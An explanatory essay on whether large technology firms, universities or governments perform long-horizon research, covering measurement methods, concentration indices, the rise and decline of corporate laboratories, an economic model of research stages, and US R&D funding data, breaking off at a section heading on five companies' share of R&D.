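# Who Does Long-Horizon Technology Research: Large Technology Firms, Universities, Nonprofits and Governments

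## What the claim says and how it can be measured

Long-horizon research is research whose sponsors expect no usable product for many years, often ten or more. Some of it concerns technologies once found mainly in science fiction, such as artificial intelligence, quantum computers, fusion power and brain-computer implants. A common view is that much of this research now happens inside a few large technology firms, here meaning Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski (2026) gives a version of this view for AI, writing that the best models, the largest computing clusters and many of the most talented researchers are becoming concentrated in a few closed laboratories.

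"Science-fiction-style" is a loose label, though companies apply it to themselves. Astro Teller runs X, Alphabet's laboratory for moonshots, which are projects that attempt a very large technical advance despite a high chance of failure. In an interview with Fortune (2014), he said a moonshot needs a huge problem, a radical solution in the form of a "science fiction-sounding product or service", and some reason to believe that it could work. Axios' *Silicon Valley fixated on sci fi* (2017) lists typical examples. Alphabet was investing in extending human life, Facebook (now Meta) was working on typing with brain waves, and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, wanted to go to Mars.

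The same list also includes entries that don't belong to large technology firms. Google's co-founder Larry Page was backing a flying-car company, Kitty Hawk, and Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan were spending their own fortune on curing diseases. A founder's private money is easy to mistake for the company's research budget. A project can also have a futuristic aim without being research. In *We Choose to Go to the Moon*, Teller (2019) recalls that Page said no when he asked him in 2010 whether X was a research center.

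### Long-horizon, high-risk and basic research

"Long-horizon", "high-risk" and "basic" describe different aspects of research, though people often use them interchangeably. "Long-horizon" refers to time. "High-risk" research will probably fail but would pay off greatly if it succeeded. "Basic" refers to purpose. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the handbook that national statistical offices follow, gives the standard definition of basic research as work done to gain knowledge "without any particular application or use in view".

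Research can be long-term, high-risk or basic without being all three. Google's Loon project, which set out to deliver internet access from high-altitude balloons, was high-risk; Teller told Fortune that the team spent almost a year trying to show that it would not work. It was not basic research, because it had a practical application from the start. The OECD's examples include researchers who plant experimental forests and vary the spacing of the trees to slow the spread of disease. This work is long-term because the trees have to grow, but it has a practical aim and carries little risk. Studying a class of chemical reactions is basic research under the OECD's definition, but it may well produce results within a year or two.

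High-risk/high-reward research still overlaps a good deal with long-horizon research. According to the OECD working paper *Quantitative indicators for high-risk/high-reward research*, such research tends to be more basic, more general and more novel than other work. Those traits go with long time horizons, high uncertainty and large spillovers, which are benefits to people who did not pay for the research. These three features are also the usual reasons for public funding, since a company cannot easily charge for benefits that go to others. Ben Reinhardt's essay *How can we enable more science fiction to become reality?* describes technology that is "too researchy for a startup and too engineering-heavy for academia".

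### Three forms of the claim

The popular claim bundles together three statements that need separate evidence:

- A field is **company-led** if companies do more of its research than universities and governments do.
- It is **concentrated** if a few companies do most of the research that companies do.
- It is **led by large technology firms** if the companies at the top are Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and not, for example, drug makers, aerospace contractors or start-ups.

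Any of these claims can be true without the others. If three hundred small start-ups did nearly all the work in a field, it would be company-led but not concentrated. If governments did most of the work in another field and two firms did the rest, its commercial research would be concentrated, but the field would not be company-led. Two rocket makers might dominate a field in which no large technology firm has a laboratory.

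Writers easily switch from one form of the claim to another. In *Who Should Pay for “Moon Shots”?*, written in *Scientific American* for the fiftieth anniversary of the first moon landing, the astrophysicists Avi Loeb and Anjali Tripathi said that companies "like Amazon, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and SpaceX" fund the majority of American research and development (R&D). Companies funded about three quarters of it in 2023, according to *Discovery* (2025), a report by the National Science Board of the US National Science Foundation. But that share covers the whole business sector, including makers of medicines, which alone carried out about a sixth of US business R&D in 2022. The three-quarters figure shows that American R&D is company-led but is no evidence for either of the other two forms of the claim.

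OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX don't fit neatly into this scheme. OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose, which the nonprofit still controls. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft received 27% of the new company and kept access to its technology through 2032. Anthropic and SpaceX began as start-ups. Like OpenAI's commercial arm, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). Amazon's stake in Anthropic was in the mid-to-high teens by percentage in June 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and Google's was roughly 14%, according to the website The State of AI. Both figures predate the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing.

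"Start-up" describes these companies' origins rather than their size; investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in June 2026. All three are companies, so they count towards whether a few companies dominate, but they are not large technology firms if the criterion is control. Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI, but a nonprofit controls it, whereas Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet. Someone who cares more about who profits, or who supplies the computers, could reasonably group OpenAI with Microsoft. The sections that follow classify companies by who controls them, and refer to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as frontier AI companies, meaning companies that build the most capable AI models.

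### Who pays, who does the work, and what kind of work it is

Official statistics distinguish between who funds research and who performs it. In software the two are nearly always the same. The National Science Board's figures for 2022 show that American companies in the information industry paid for 99% of the R&D they performed. Aerospace manufacturers paid for only 39% of theirs, and the federal government covered more than half. Aerospace research therefore looks corporate when counted by performer but mostly public when counted by funder. Both counts are correct, so people who disagree about who "does" aerospace research may be using different counts.

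The OECD divides R&D into basic research, applied research and experimental development. Like basic research, applied research seeks new knowledge, but towards a specific practical aim. Experimental development uses existing knowledge to make or improve products and processes. For carbon fibre, finding out how the fibres' properties change with their position in a structure is basic research. Working out a method to process the fibres precisely on an industrial scale is applied research, and testing new composites for different uses is experimental development. Not every technology passes through the three in that order, since development can raise questions for basic research and basic research can lead straight to a product.

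A company can do basic research with a direction. The OECD calls basic research "oriented" when the sponsor has no specific use in mind but expects the knowledge to help with a recognised problem. Its manual lists the search for alternative methods of computation, such as quantum computation, as basic research. But it also advises statisticians to classify each project separately, and a company's quantum programme in 2026 may well include basic research, applied research and experimental development. Much corporate basic research is probably oriented. Donovan (2026) observes in *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?* that industry funds early-stage work mainly where it matches business aims, as in AI and quantum computing. Research without such aims, such as studying gila monster venom before anyone knew it might help to treat obesity, is still funded largely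 by the federal government.

The other detail is where experimental development ends. To count as R&D, work must be novel, creative, uncertain in outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. A carmaker that tests an unproven technology for a new model is doing experimental development. Once the tests have resolved the uncertainty, the remaining work to bring the car to market is product development and falls outside R&D. Market research and tooling up a factory are also excluded. The OECD acknowledges that drawing the line can take "engineering judgement".

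None of the three categories is the same as long-horizon research. A prototype fusion plant counts as experimental development, even though it may be decades from selling any electricity. NCSES, the US government's statistical office for science, classifies about two thirds of all American R&D as experimental development (*U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, 2026). Government laboratories do such work as well as private businesses. Donovan notes that it makes up 74% of the R&D in the US government's own laboratories, and much of it is military. We can therefore infer little from a large R&D budget alone about how much distant or speculative work it pays for.

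### Four measures and how each can mislead

Testing any form of the claim requires counting something, usually spending, equipment, people or results. The first three are inputs, and a large input does not guarantee a result.

**Spending** is the most familiar measure, but company accounts are a weak source for it because the R&D line in an annual report can mix research with routine work on existing products. Official surveys have a similar problem. NCSES found that some companies, in answering the survey for 2023, removed spending that did not meet the definition of R&D. This correction noticeably lowered the national total, and the figures for 2023 and 2024 are not fully comparable with those for earlier years. The official tables also report R&D by industry, not by company, and assign each company to a single industry based on the main business its domestic R&D serves. They can show whether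 a field is company-led, but measuring how concentrated R&D is among companies requires the companies' own accounts, despite their mixing of research and routine work.

**Equipment**, in AI, mostly means compute, the computing power used to train, study and run models. Analysts often count it in equivalents of one chip, Nvidia's H100. Counting chips by owner can mislead because the owner may not be the user. According to The State of AI, Anthropic has reportedly agreed to pay SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month through 2029 for computing capacity, which a count by owner would attribute to SpaceX. The same problem arises on a larger scale with the hyperscalers, the companies that own very large data centres (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), because they rent out capacity as a business. A count by owner also includes chips that run models for customers rather than for research. Outside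 AI, there is no common unit for adding up equipment as different as test reactors and launch pads.

Research can also be measured by counting **people**, but each method has gaps. *Leading AI companies*, from the research group Epoch AI, has data on the staff of the main AI developers and a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI. But total headcounts include sales staff and lawyers, and a job posting is not yet a hire. Many studies instead identify researchers by the papers they publish and the employers listed on them. For this subject, the most serious flaw in that method is that it misses scientists who leave a university for a company and stop publishing, so it records the university's loss but not the company's gain. A careless count can also include professors twice if they hold a post at a company.

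**Results** are closest to what people want to know, but they are the hardest to compare. Counting papers favours universities because, as the OECD notes, scientists usually publish basic research, while businesses protect their findings by secrecy or intellectual property. Counting finished AI systems favours companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that industry now produces over 90% of notable AI models, meaning those that Epoch AI lists for their performance, historical importance or citations. It also finds that developers disclose least about the most capable systems. A list of models credits whoever built the final system, even where the central ideas came from a university. Every count of results also leaves out failures, which is a serious gap for high-risk research because most of the projects will have failed, and the organisation that took the most risks may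 have little to show.

### Measuring concentration

Once each organisation has a share of something, whether dollars, chips, researchers or papers, two simple formulas describe how concentrated it is. The top-n share adds up the shares of the n largest organisations. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) squares every organisation's percentage share and adds the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²

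where s₁ is the share of the first organisation and N is the number of organisations. Suppose that four companies do all the research in a field, with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%. The top-two share is 70%, and the HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A single monopolist would score 10,000. Ten equal companies score 1,000, as in the Minneapolis Fed's *A widget example of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2000). Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, which for the four companies is about 3.3.

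Squaring the shares gives the largest ones the most weight. A company with 1% adds one point and a company with 40% adds 1,600, so missing data on small players has little effect as long as the total is roughly correct. The top-n share requires even less data, only the leaders' figures and the total, but it doesn't reflect how evenly the leaders' combined share is divided. A field where the top two hold 35% each has the same top-two share as one where they hold 60% and 10%.

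American competition authorities generally treat a market above 1,800 points as highly concentrated and one between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*. They use these thresholds to judge mergers between sellers. For research, the thresholds give a rough sense of scale but have no legal or scientific standing.

Companies can together dominate a field even if no single company does. The table compares the four-company field with two other invented ones. In the start-up field, thirty companies have 3% each and ten universities have 1% each. In the public field, forty government laboratories and universities have 2% each and two companies have 10% each.

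| Invented field | Companies' share | Top-two share | HHI, all organisations | HHI, companies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies | 100% | 70% | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Start-up field | 90% | 6% | 280 | 333 |
| Public field | 20% | 20% | 360 | 5,000 |

The start-up field is overwhelmingly company-led but has almost no concentration. In the public field, two companies do all the corporate research but only a fifth of the total research, and the index is 5,000 if only companies are counted. Any concentration figure therefore needs to be reported with its denominator, such as corporate research or all research.

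Ownership also affects the measures. When two organisations with shares a and b become one, the HHI rises by 2ab. If the companies with 20 and 10% in the four-company field turned out to have the same owner, the index would rise from 3,000 to 3,400 without any change in who does the research. The index therefore depends on whether OpenAI is counted together with Microsoft. Neither formula takes account of which organisations hold the shares, so only the list of companies can show whether large technology firms lead a field.

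The largest source of disagreement is how to define the field. Macheel (2024), an explainer on the index for competition policy, calls it a crude measure that depends critically on how the market is defined, and lawyers fight over whether Apple competes in phones, in smartphones or only in smartphones of a certain quality. AI research has the same problem. The field includes thousands of university groups if it covers everyone who trains or studies a model, but only a handful of organisations if it is limited to those that can train a new frontier model, which Konwinski says costs billions of dollars. The narrower definition almost guarantees that the field will be concentrated.

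## Why companies took up, dropped and resumed long-horizon research

From the 1930s to the 1980s, a few American companies led long-horizon research through laboratories whose scientists won Nobel prizes and published as much as leading university departments. Many of these companies later closed their laboratories or turned them towards product development. In the 2010s, large technology firms began building research groups again, mainly in AI. The economic reasons for each change give some guide to which fields companies enter and how long they stay.

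### What the old laboratories produced

American companies in the late nineteenth century mostly bought their inventions from outsiders. In 1885 the head of American Bell Telephone's patent department said that it "never will pay commercially, to keep an establishment of professional inventors" (quoted in Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2019, *The Changing Structure of American Innovation*).

American Bell's successor, AT&T, owned Bell Labs, the best known corporate laboratory. At its peak in the late 1960s, Bell Labs employed 15,000 people, about 1,200 of them with PhDs. A team there invented the transistor in 1947, and the laboratory supported Claude Shannon in developing information theory, the mathematics behind digital communication. Fourteen Bell Labs alumni won Nobel Prizes.

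DuPont began by making explosives and lacquers, and its polymer research led to neoprene and nylon. In the 1960s its central laboratory published more papers in the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* than MIT and Caltech combined. IBM made many of the main advances in mainframe computers, and two of its scientists in Zurich won the 1986 Nobel prize in physics for the scanning tunnelling microscope. Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) built the first personal computer with a graphical interface in the 1970s, along with the laser printer and Ethernet networking.

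Most of this research, including the work that led to the transistor, had a practical purpose even when the science was fundamental. Physicists at Purdue University and engineers at General Electric (GE) had worked on solid-state electronics since the early 1940s, but Bell Labs succeeded because its physicists and chemists worked alongside metallurgists who had learned to purify semiconductors while making radar parts during the war. Such teams changed invention well beyond the famous laboratories. *Industrial Research Labs Powered the Golden Age of U.S. Innovation* (2026), from Harvard's Growth Lab, uses an analysis of 1.6 million patents to link the early industrial laboratories and the rise of professional engineers to a surge in novel inventions.

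### Why the research paid

GE opened its laboratory in 1900, after German chemists developed lamps that threatened its light-bulb business. American universities could offer little help, as Americans had earned only 73 PhDs in physics and 101 in chemistry by 1897. Ashish Arora says in *The New Architecture of American Innovation*, a Fuqua School of Business interview about the history of corporate research, that very few university scientists then understood which filaments would work well or why bulbs blackened. GE's own researchers solved these problems with tungsten filaments and gas-filled bulbs.

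Buying patents was a poor substitute for employing scientists. In the 1910s DuPont repeatedly failed to make viscose rayon from British patents because it lacked the expertise to understand them. Arora and Belenzon's 2023 summary, *The Changing Structure of American Innovation*, which has the same title as the 2019 history, reports on company data from the 1920s and 1930s. The companies most inclined to invest in science used advanced technology in fields where American universities lagged, such as electronics and polymer chemistry. Universities were also short of equipment. Wallace Carothers, the inventor of nylon, left Harvard for DuPont, which offered costly instruments and more time for research. One such instrument was the molecular still, which removed water from chemical reactions.

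Market power made long-horizon research a safer investment, because a dominant company has fewer competitors who can use its discoveries and so keeps more of their value. AT&T ran most of the American telephone system, so it stood to gain more than anyone else from a more efficient communication network. Xerox was in an even safer position. It began selling copiers based on xerography in 1950, when hardly anyone else was interested, and its patents on a range of related techniques protected its profits for more than two decades.

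Dominance also attracted antitrust enforcement, which pushed companies towards research because those that could not buy their competitors had to grow by developing new products. Justice Department investigations in the 1940s helped persuade DuPont's managers to rely on the company's own research instead of buying technology. In 1956, AT&T settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license all 7,820 of its existing patents to American companies for free. Arora and colleagues cite an estimate that this increased later inventions building on those patents by 14%, with most of the increase coming from young and small companies. Antitrust enforcement therefore encouraged large companies to do research but made it harder for them to keep the results to themselves. Arora calls antitrust a "double-edged sword" because it can also reduce the profits that pay for long-term research.

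### Public money behind the corporate laboratories

Governments shared much of the cost and risk. Federal spending on R&D rose from $83 million in 1940 to $1.3 billion in 1945, and wartime successes such as radar, mass-produced penicillin and the atomic bomb convinced politicians that science was worth funding in peacetime. Federal research money for universities, in 1982 dollars, grew from about $420 million in the mid-1930s to more than $2 billion in 1960 and $8.5 billion in 1985. This money paid to train the scientists whom companies hired. It also made universities independent enough to stop tailoring their research to industry.

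The Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) in 1958. ARPA chose technologies that already existed in some form but could be greatly improved, and paid universities, companies and government laboratories to advance them towards a defined goal. This differed from the approach of agencies that mainly funded professors' own proposals. In the 1960s ARPA helped to establish university computer science departments, including Carnegie Mellon's. It also funded a group at the Stanford Research Institute that developed the mouse, hypertext and forerunners of the graphical interface. PARC later hired many of that group's researchers. If research is counted by who performed it, PARC's personal computer is attributed to Xerox, although several of its main ideas came from publicly funded work.

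Public and corporate research were just as closely connected in lasers. Charles Townes of Columbia University and Arthur Schawlow of Bell Labs wrote the main theoretical paper in 1958. By 1963, industrial scientists were writing 71% of American papers on lasers, helped by both military and civilian funding. Companies led the field by that measure, but the government helped fund it and was a likely customer.

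The prospect of government orders mattered as much as research grants. During the Cold War, a company that won a military research contest could often expect a production contract without further competition. Arora and Belenzon report that such non-competitive contracts fell from nearly 60% of federal contracts in 1980 to about 30% by the mid-1990s. Companies could therefore be less sure that the government would buy what their laboratories developed.

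### The withdrawal from science

By then many companies were already moving away from research. AT&T handed Bell Labs to a new company, Lucent, in 1996, and Xerox turned PARC into a separate company in 2002. IBM redirected its research towards commercial uses in the 1990s. Its former research director Ralph Gomory told Arora and colleagues that IBM had played down the scanning tunnelling microscope to investors because it feared its share price would fall. DuPont closed its central research laboratory in 2016 under pressure from an activist investor. Its scientists had published 749 articles in 1994 but 245 in 2015, while its annual patent filings more than doubled between 1994 and 2012.

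Famous closures could give a misleading picture if other companies were expanding. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, in *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, therefore examined more than 4,000 listed American companies that did R&D and held at least one patent. They linked 452,297 scientific articles published between 1980 and 2006 to these companies, using the employers listed on each article. They measured research by articles and development by patents.

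Companies that published research averaged about 60% fewer articles a year by the end of the period, while the average number of patents roughly doubled. Part of the fall came from new companies that published little or nothing, but publications also fell by about 20% a decade within individual companies. Companies that were already publishing in the early 1980s reduced their output by about a quarter in ten years, from around 19 articles a year to 14. Publications fell by over 30% a decade in the most influential quarter of journals and barely fell in the least influential quarter. Drug companies, by contrast, published more articles overall but fewer in influential journals.

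Companies might have published less because research had become less valuable to them or more expensive, or because they had grown more secretive. Arora and colleagues used market prices to distinguish between these explanations. Among companies with established research programmes, the stock-market value associated with one article fell from about $900,000 in the 1980s to about $295,000 in the following decade. Higher research costs alone should have raised that value, since competitors would have had to pay more to match a strong scientific record.

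Takeover prices are evidence against secrecy as the main explanation. A buyer that valued science should have paid for it whether or not it planned to publish afterwards. In the earlier years of a sample of 26,884 acquisitions, buyers paid more for companies with more publications. This premium had disappeared by the later years, although buyers continued to pay for patents. These results are correlations, and publications are an imperfect measure of scientific ability, but the prices suggest that research became less valuable to companies.

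Science remained at least as useful for invention as before. Patents cited scientific articles more often, and the cited articles were no older on average. Companies still needed science but had less reason to do the research themselves.

American businesses' spending on basic and applied research rose in the 1980s and then barely grew between 1990 and 2010, so "withdrawal" can suggest a larger fall in spending than took place. Research fell from about 30% of business R&D in 1985 to less than 20% in 2015 because companies were growing and spending more on development. Business R&D also became less concentrated in large companies. Those with more than 10,000 employees accounted for 73% of R&D without federal funding in 1985 and 51% in 2008.

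### Spillovers to rivals

Companies do less research than would be best for society because they can't charge for spillovers, the benefits their research brings to others. Xerox's PARC lab is the usual example. Steve Jobs visited in 1979 and used many of its ideas in Apple's Lisa and Macintosh computers, and a PARC researcher who had built an early word processor took his expertise to Microsoft. Xerox still recovered its spending on PARC with earnings from the laser printer, which was close to its copier business.

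Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020), in *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, separate these two effects. A company gains when research makes its own inventions cheaper or better. It loses when the same research helps a competitor to invent something that takes away its customers. The return on a little more research is therefore:

saving on the company's own inventions − profit lost to rivals' inventions − cost of the research

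To estimate the first two terms, the economists collected about 800,000 articles published between 1980 and 2015 by employees of 3,807 listed American companies, and checked which patents cited them. They counted citations from a company's own patents as internal use and citations from other companies' patents as spillovers, giving more weight to spillovers between companies that sold similar products.

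Companies had a higher market value and went on to publish more when their own patents cited their research, and had a lower value and published less when rivals' patents cited it. A promising field attracts more research from everybody, which could hide the harm from rivals using a company's research. Arora and colleagues therefore used differences in R&D tax credits between American states, which make rivals' research cheaper without making the field more promising. By this method, about two internal citations offset the loss in market value from three citations by rivals, and the ratio for future research output was nearly the same. They don't claim to have proved cause and effect, and their estimate of the benefit from internal use could still be too high.

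Over time, rivals seem to have gained more from a company's research relative to the company itself. According to Arora and Belenzon, a company's own patents and its rivals' patents cited its science at similar rates in 1985, but by 2015 the rivals' rate was about twice as high. Competitors had also become faster. Xerox had benefited from years in which other companies showed little interest in xerography. But when IBM's Zurich laboratory announced high-temperature superconductivity in the late 1980s, other laboratories, including Bell Labs, made important further discoveries within weeks.

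Other changes reduced the benefits of in-house research. From the 1980s, investors urged companies to sell off unrelated businesses, which left fewer places to use an unexpected discovery. Antitrust enforcement relaxed, and it became easier to obtain new technology by buying a start-up. In a survey of American companies that had innovated between 2007 and 2009, 49% said that their most important new product had originated outside the company. Spillovers explain part of the withdrawal, but the data on them can't show how much of it these other changes would have caused anyway.

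### Did universities fill the gap?

One objection is that the decline matters less than it appears because universities took over the work. Their share of American basic and applied research rose from 23.8% in 1985 to 33.6%, or $61 billion, in 2015. In 1980 Congress had made it easier for them to license inventions from federally funded research, and venture capitalists financed many of the start-ups that developed those inventions. Companies that could buy the results had less need for their own laboratories. Companies also still funded 43% of American research in 2017.

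The objection is right about the volume of science. It also helps explain why companies withdrew, since strong universities removed one of the original reasons for having a corporate laboratory. It is less clear whether university science reaches products as easily as corporate science does. Arora and colleagues cite a study of discoveries that companies and universities had each published separately, in which the corporate articles were 23% more likely to attract citations. They attribute such differences to the way corporate laboratories combine several disciplines and work on specific problems. University researchers more often produce an insight that somebody else has to turn into a working process.

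*The reorganization of the American innovation ecosystem and the challenge of translating science* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2025) examines the same question using data on patents that cite scientific articles.

They found that patents had become less likely to draw on novel science, and that this decline was associated with large companies' withdrawal from research, especially in the physical sciences. Venture-backed start-ups reversed the trend in the fields they entered, but these were mostly the life sciences and information technology. Both large companies and start-ups neglected chemicals and materials. The objection is therefore fairly strong for medicines and software, but weak for technologies that need years of engineering before anyone knows whether they will sell.

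### A model of who should do each stage

Spillovers are a reason to subsidise research, but they don't explain why the money should go to a university instead of a company. In *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) offer an explanation that doesn't depend on spillovers. They assume that a company can fully own an idea at any stage of its development, and ask where each stage of research should take place.

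In their model, an idea must succeed at each of several stages to earn the prize. At each stage, scientists can take a practical approach, which may advance the project, or an alternative approach, which doesn't advance it but which they may enjoy more. A university promises to let them choose, which a company can't credibly do because its owner can always order them to take the practical approach. Scientists value this freedom, so they accept lower pay at a university.

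Let p be the chance of success under direction, and α the chance that scientists would choose the practical approach anyway. V is the value of completing the stage. If the university wage is w, a university can expect:

αpV − w

A company succeeds more often but has to pay extra. If z is the compensation that a scientist requires for doing the less attractive work, the company can expect:

pV − w − (1 − α)z

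The company does better whenever pV is greater than z. V is the prize at the last stage and the expected value of the rest of the project at earlier stages, so the calculation starts at the last stage and works backwards.

Suppose a stage succeeds with probability 0.5 when researchers are directed and 0.25 when they choose their own work, and costs 8 in a company and 2 in a university. Then α is 0.5 and z is 12, and a company should run any stage whose completion is worth more than 24. The table gives the results for a project with three stages.

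| Prize | Stage | Value of completing it | Expected value in a company | Expected value in a university | Better place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 100 | 42 | 23 | Company |
| 100 | 2 | 42 | 13 | 8.5 | Company |
| 100 | 1 | 13 | −1.5 | 1.25 | University |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1,000 | 492 | 248 | Company |
| 1,000 | 2 | 492 | 238 | 121 | Company |
| 1,000 | 1 | 238 | 111 | 57.5 | Company |

With a prize of 100, the project makes sense only if a university starts it and a company finishes it. A company running all three stages would expect to lose 1.5, and a university about 1.1. With a prize of 1,000, a company should run all three stages. At that prize, a university should run the first stage only if the project has at least six stages.

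Aghion and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, it is never best for a university to take over a project from a company, even if some late stages are much riskier than early ones. They also show that companies can take over too soon. In their example of an eight-stage project, the best plan leaves three stages to universities and gives the project a 7.8% chance of success. If companies take over as soon as they can make a profit, universities keep only one stage and the chance falls to 4.4%, because companies pay scientists more and so hire fewer of them. The example exaggerates the difference by assuming that academic scientists cost nothing.

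Companies that take over research early may also ignore unexpected discoveries. Scientists who abandon the practical approach sometimes open up a new line of research. If that line is many stages from a product, a company paying corporate wages will not pursue it, but academics may do so out of interest.

### What the model leaves out

The case for universities depends on how much less they pay scientists. Companies can raise the chance of success by directing scientists' work, so universities are cheaper for the same chance only if companies' costs are higher by a larger factor. In the worked example, the company pays four times as much for twice the chance, but actual pay differences are much smaller. Aghion and colleagues cite a study of biologists with several job offers, which implies that scientists give up roughly 20 to 30% of salary for more freedom. At that premium, the wage argument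 holds only if direction improves the odds by less than 20 to 30%. The economists reply that the study leaves out scientists who would refuse a company job at any salary, and that companies also have to pay supervisors.

The omission of equipment costs is more serious for AI. The model counts only wages as costs and treats laboratory equipment only as a way for an owner to control what scientists do. Adding equipment that costs 4 per stage to the worked example raises the company's cost to 12 and the university's to 6. The company now pays twice as much for twice the chance of success, which cancels the university's advantage. If equipment costs more than 4 per stage, no stage belongs in a university. Judged by expected profit, either a company should run it or nobody should. A government can still fund the work, but it has to pay for the equipment as well as the scientists.

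The model also leaves out spillovers, competition between companies, and owners who care about more than money, such as a founder who pays for a space programme or a moonshot laboratory like Google's X partly out of personal interest.

### Why companies returned in AI

In 2019 Arora and colleagues thought that large corporate laboratories were unlikely to regain their former importance, but that they had clear advantages in AI. Google employed more than 1,700 AI researchers in 2018, and companies' share of papers at leading AI venues had tripled between 2004 and 2016. Companies' share of notable AI models has since risen to over 90%, by Stanford HAI's count.

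The order of events fits the model. Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, was a pioneer of neural networks, the technique behind modern AI. In 2012 AlexNet, a network built under his supervision, became the first to bring the error rate in a well-known image-recognition contest below 25%. Google bought Hinton's start-up in 2013 and the AI company DeepMind in 2014. University researchers had completed some of the early stages, and the next stages had become valuable enough for companies to fund.

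The prize may have grown, or useful products may have come closer to completion. Both raise the value of completing a stage, so they have the same effect in the model. But a larger prize could persuade a company to fund work that won't pay off for ten years. If products had come closer to completion instead, much corporate AI research was never long-horizon. Google's work on machine translation supports the second explanation, at least for the early years, because the company already had a translation service to improve.

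Equipment and data probably explain more than the model's trade-off between pay and freedom. Arora and colleagues describe a Google collection of 300 million labelled images, compared with about 1 million in ImageNet, one of the largest public collections from a university. The translation project had 31 authors and drew on linguists, statisticians, software engineers and the designers of Google's own AI chips. Universities had plenty of ideas about neural networks but could not match these resources, much as they could not match DuPont's instruments in the 1920s. Even with a large grant to buy chips, a university can't easily get the data that a company collects from its users.

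These resources also help explain why Google and Facebook published so much of their early AI research despite the risk of spillovers. A competitor could read the papers but had neither the same data nor as many users to serve. AT&T was in a similar position with its telephone network. This protection weakens when several companies have comparable data, chips and customers. The spillover results suggest that companies will then publish less or do less research. Companies lose less by withholding papers than by cutting research, so a fall in corporate AI papers would not by itself show that they were withdrawing from research again.

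Antitrust pressure is a weaker explanation. It once made buying competitors difficult, so companies built laboratories instead, but Google built up its AI research partly through acquisitions. Arora and colleagues suggest that technology giants may also see research of military or geopolitical importance as protection against antitrust action. This is plausible, but they have no data to test it.

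## Money and computing power

American companies fund about four times as much R&D as the federal government. The five large technology firms account for about 15% of the R&D spending of the 2,000 companies worldwide that spend the most on it. AI computing power is far more concentrated, with the five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owning about 71% of it, although they rent much of it to other companies.

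### National spending on R&D

Organisations in the United States spent $937 billion on R&D in 2023, and NCSES estimates $993 billion for 2024. The split between research and development has hardly changed in seventy years.

| Type of R&D | Share in 1953 | Spending in 2023 | Share in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 9% | $138 billion | 15% |
| Applied research | 25% | $174 billion | 19% |
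| Experimental development | 66% | $625 billion | 67% |

Basic research has grown relative to applied research, so the growth of corporate funding hasn't pushed basic research out of the national total. The sources of funding have changed more. Federal funding peaked at 1.86% of GDP in 1964, when business funding was below 1%. By 2024, federal funding had fallen to 0.63% and business funding had risen to 2.54%.

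Funding can grow even as its share of GDP falls. After inflation, federal funding grew by about $7 billion between 2023 and 2024, and business funding by $17 billion. The US government's R&D budget then fell 7.8% in real terms in 2025, according to OECD data reported in Gibson's *Digital firms drive surge in business R&D* (2026). Business's share of R&D has also grown in other rich countries. Across the OECD, it rose from 67% in 2010 to 73% in 2024 (OECD, 2026).

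Taxpayers cover some of the R&D spending recorded as business funding. Tax incentives made up 18% of OECD governments' support for R&D in 2024, up from 6% in 2000. Government R&D budgets do not include them. These incentives rarely favour one research goal over another, so they give governments little say in what companies study.

The change in how companies reported their R&D for 2023 lowered the American total by an unknown amount. NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $892 Billion in 2022* had projected $940 billion for 2023, only $3 billion more than the figure published a year later. The reporting change could still have lowered the total by more than $3 billion if other companies spent more than expected. Small movements in the business share after 2022 therefore mean little, but even a correction of tens of billions of dollars would leave business funding far above federal funding.

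### Who pays for basic research

The federal government was still the largest funder of basic research in 2023, though its lead had shrunk. According to AAU, an association of American research universities, the federal share fell from 52% in 2012 to 41% in 2023, while the business share rose from 21% to an estimated 35%. Of the $138 billion total in 2023, about $57 billion came from the federal government and $48 billion from business. If both shares had kept changing at the same average rate, business would have caught up in about 2026.

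For universities, corporate money is a poor substitute for federal money. Companies do most of their R&D themselves, whereas the federal government pays for a great deal of work outside its own laboratories. It funded $142 billion of R&D in 2023 (in 2017 dollars), of which universities spent $44 billion and businesses $27 billion. According to NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures, by source of funds*, universities spent $117.7 billion on R&D in the 2024 fiscal year. The federal government supplied $64.7 billion of that and businesses $6.4 billion, or about 5%.

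The gap between company and university research spending is much wider in AI than in science as a whole. AI made up 9% of American corporate R&D in 2023, up from about 3% in 2019, according to EconoTimes' *US businesses fund larger share of corporate research spending* (2026), which summarises work by researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion* gives the corporate total for 2023, of which 9% is about $65 billion. Universities spent $4.0 billion on all of computer and information science in fiscal 2024.

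This comparison is rough because companies classify their own spending, can count work on AI chips as both AI and nanotechnology, and probably spent much of the $65 billion on development rather than research. But even if only a tenth of it were research, American companies would still have spent more on AI research than universities spent on all of computer science.

### Five companies' share of corporate R&D

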